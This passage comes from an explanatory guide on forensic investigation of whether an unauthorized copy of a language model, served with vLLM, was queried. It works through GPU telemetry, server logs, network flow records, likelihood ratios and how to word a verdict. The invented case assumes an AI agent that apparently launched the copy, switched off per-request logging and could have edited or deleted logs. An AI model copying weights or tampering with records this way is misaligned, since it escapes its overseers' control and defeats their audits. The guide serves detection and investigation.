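| 15:10:00 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 398 W | 100% | 0.0 GB/s | Unexplained burst |
| 15:10:30 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Loaded and idle |
| 15:40:00 | 74.1 GB | 1,980 MHz | 121 W | 0% | 0.0 GB/s | Loaded and idle |

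Both bursts of start-up computation fell between readings. The only trace of them is the jump in memory use from 15 to 74 GB, when vLLM reserved its KV cache.

**Telemetry alone.** The machine has only one GPU, so there is no doubt about which one was used. The copy's process probably caused the burst. A program that had just started would have needed its own CUDA context, which took up about half a gigabyte in Vadari's tests, but memory use did not rise at all. The power draw is also plausible for a model answering a request. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a paper on the energy efficiency of inference, cites measurements of about 300 watts for an H100 with one request in progress and 600 watts with 128.

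It is hard to rule out a restart as the cause of the burst. vLLM now has saved compiled code, so a restart might take only about 25 seconds. The server could have stopped just after 15:09:30, reloaded the weights, reserved its cache again and been running dummy passes at 15:10:00. That would produce exactly the readings in the table.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here, the explanations are that the server answered one request around 15:10 and that it only restarted and reloaded its weights.

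- **If it answered a request:** Suppose the answer was 1,000 tokens long and took 6.5 seconds. A reading shows 100% only if its one-second window falls entirely within the answer. The window can end at any point in a stretch of 5.5 seconds, and there is one reading every 30 seconds, so the probability is 5.5 ÷ 30, or about 18%.
- **If it restarted:** The window has to fall within the last burst of start-up, when vLLM records its CUDA graphs, because memory use is back at 74 GB by then. Suppose this step kept the GPU fully busy for 1.8 seconds, the longest time that Kabakibo and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. The probability is 0.8 ÷ 30, or about 2.7%.

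The likelihood ratio is 5.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 7, so these readings are about seven times as probable if the server answered a request as they would be if it had restarted. *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, has a verbal scale on which a ratio between 3 and 10 means that the evidence is "slightly more probable" under one explanation than under the other.

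The figure of 7 depends heavily on the assumptions. If recording the graphs took 1.2 seconds, the ratio would be about 27. If the answer were only 300 tokens long, the ratio would be close to 1, and the burst would not help in choosing between the explanations. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that a likelihood ratio is personal to whoever calculates it, and recommends exploring the range of values that reasonable assumptions produce. Here, the range of 1 to 27 represents the strength of the evidence more accurately than the single figure does.

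A likelihood ratio of 7 also doesn't mean that the odds are 7 to 1 that the server answered a request. That mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. As *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains, the ratio has to be multiplied by the odds from before anyone saw the evidence:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

If a request and a restart seemed equally probable before the readings, the probability of a request is now about 88%. But suppose a supervising program restarts this server every hour, and nobody is known to have its address. The investigator might then have thought beforehand that a restart was 20 times as probable as a request. After the readings, the odds of a request against a restart are 7 to 20, so the probability of a request is only about 26%.

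It would also be wrong to multiply separate ratios for the power and utilization readings. The same second of work raised both, so the investigator would be counting it twice. The Forensic Science Regulator warns about experts making this error when they combine evidence.

A reading from the GPU's energy counter could have helped much more, but the owner didn't store one. At 400 watts, a 6.5-second answer uses about 1,800 joules more than idling. The dummy passes of a restart would use at most about 700 joules extra at the same power, so the reading could probably have distinguished the two. On telemetry alone, the verdict is "loaded, use undetermined".

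The owner then finds vLLM's log on the server, with a single "Application startup complete" message at 14:01:38. The agent had switched off the lines for individual messages, but the log still has vLLM's five-second summaries. The summary at 15:09:58 shows an average of 77 generated tokens per second, and the one at 15:10:03 shows 123. Over five seconds each, that makes 1,000 tokens. No other summary shows any generated tokens.

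A restart would have produced a second ready message, and dummy passes don't add to the token count. The verdict is now "queried", provided the log is genuine. The agent had administrator rights and could have edited the log, but it matches the GPU readings, which the owner kept on a different machine. An agent would also have more reason to delete the record of an answer than to invent one. The entries for 15:10 are therefore more trustworthy than the absence of entries at other times.

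The hosting provider's network flow records survive only from 15:00 onwards. They show one connection to vLLM's port, from an address outside the provider's network, lasting from 15:09:55 to 15:10:02. It carried 2 KB in and 260 KB out. The outgoing data is about the right size for 1,000 tokens sent one at a time, and far too large for a health check or an error message.

The agent couldn't have altered these records, so the conclusion no longer depends on the log. They also show that the request came from another machine, so it wasn't a test the agent ran on the server itself. The owner can now say that the copy answered at least one request, at about 15:10, for a program at that address. The records don't contain the question or show what anyone did with the answer.

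A restart would have explained the same burst if the log had contained a second ready message at 15:10:01 and no generated tokens, and the flow records had shown no connection. The copy would then have run at least twice, with no sign that anyone had queried it.

### When the records show nothing

Finding no sign of use supports the claim that the copy was never queried, but only to the extent that a query would have left a trace.

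Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, discuss a Swiss case that depended on this kind of reasoning. A man suspected of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife appealed against an extension of his detention. Police had detected no signals from his mobile devices at the scene. The court said that this did not necessarily rule out his presence. Biedermann and Vuille agree, but object that the court considered only the prosecution's side. A missing signal is more probable if he was elsewhere, so it should have counted at least a little in his favour.

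They illustrate this with assumed probabilities. If the man was the attacker, there was a 99% chance that he had his devices with him and a 90% chance that devices at the scene would be detected. Under these and similar assumptions, the missing signal was about nine times as probable if he was innocent as if he was guilty. A detected signal would have been about 470 times as probable if he was guilty. The absence of a trace is often much weaker evidence than its presence. It would be weaker still if the attacker was likely to have switched off his phone. Similarly, an empty log folder is weak evidence on a machine where an agent could have deleted the files.

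The same calculation works for a copied model. Suppose the GPU readings show no activity after start-up. They would certainly show none if nobody had used the copy, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "never queried" is 1 divided by the chance that the readings would have missed every query. With a reading every 30 seconds, the chance of missing a single 100-token answer on an H100 is about 95.2%. The chance of missing 100 such answers is 0.952^100, or about 0.7%, if their timing is unrelated to each other and to the polling.

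| Alternative to "never queried" | Chance that the readings miss every answer | Likelihood ratio for "never queried" | On the Regulator's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short answer | 95% | 1.05 | Does not help |
| 14 short answers | 50% | 2 | Does not help |
| 60 short answers | 5% | 20 | More probable |
| 100 short answers | 0.7% | 140 | Much more probable |

The LessWrong forum post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* explains why the evidence in the first row is so weak. As the chance of detecting something approaches zero, failing to detect it becomes weaker evidence that it is absent.

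To support "never queried" in the strict sense, an investigator needs a record that would have caught even one short answer. vLLM's token counter is the best candidate. Suppose it reads zero, the server process started before the weights were loaded and has not restarted, and there is a 99% chance that the counter would have registered an answer. The likelihood ratio in favor of "never queried" is then 100. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* gets the same ratio for unicorns by assuming that people would have had a 99% chance of finding them by now if they existed.

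Several records that show no requests may add no more evidence than one. If the agent wiped the disk, the server log and the shell history disappeared together, so the investigator should count their absence as one finding. A lack of requests in the provider's flow records would be a separate finding, but only about requests that crossed the network during the period those records cover. In the invented case, the flow records could not have shown a request at 14:30.

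### Wording the verdict

The Forensic Science Regulator treats where a trace came from and what somebody did as separate questions. A matching hash can establish that the files on the server are Qwen2.5-7B, but it doesn't help with the second question, which here is whether that copy answered any requests. The verdict should make clear which question it answers.

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
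| Queried | A record ties an outside request and its output to this copy at a stated time. |
| Probably queried | The copy's process computed after start-up, and other records make restarts and health checks unlikely, but no record of the request survives. |
| Loaded, use undetermined | The weights were in GPU memory, but the evidence doesn't favour either use or non-use strongly enough. |
| No use found | The investigator searched named records for a stated period and can say how much use those records would have missed. |
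| Not queried in a stated period | A record that would have caught even one short answer covers the whole period and shows none. |

"Loaded, use undetermined" will often be the right verdict for a copy discovered late. If the server has stopped, the log is gone, nobody has the agent's transcript and the GPU readings are 30 seconds apart, an investigator can usually establish that the weights were in memory but little more. The same verdict applies when there is a burst but a restart could easily explain it. In such a case, it would be wrong to choose "queried" just because the consequences would be serious, or "not queried" just because nobody has proved that the model was queried.

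A conclusion of "undetermined" should come with a statement of what is uncertain. In the invented case, before the owner found the log, that statement could have been: "A model of about 15 GB was in GPU memory from 14:01 until at least 15:40. The GPU computed at 15:10, which could have been a restart or an answer to a request. If the model gave a few short answers at other times, the readings probably missed them."

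The phrase "consistent with" is best avoided. The burst at 15:10 was consistent with both an answered request and a restart, and mentioning only one makes it sound more probable. The Regulator's guidance advises against the phrase when an expert has only one side's account, for much the same reason. It also treats "I found none" as a statement of fact and "none was present" as a conclusion that may not follow. For a copied model, the factual version is "I found no answered requests in the server log from 14:01 to 15:40", which a reader can check against the log.
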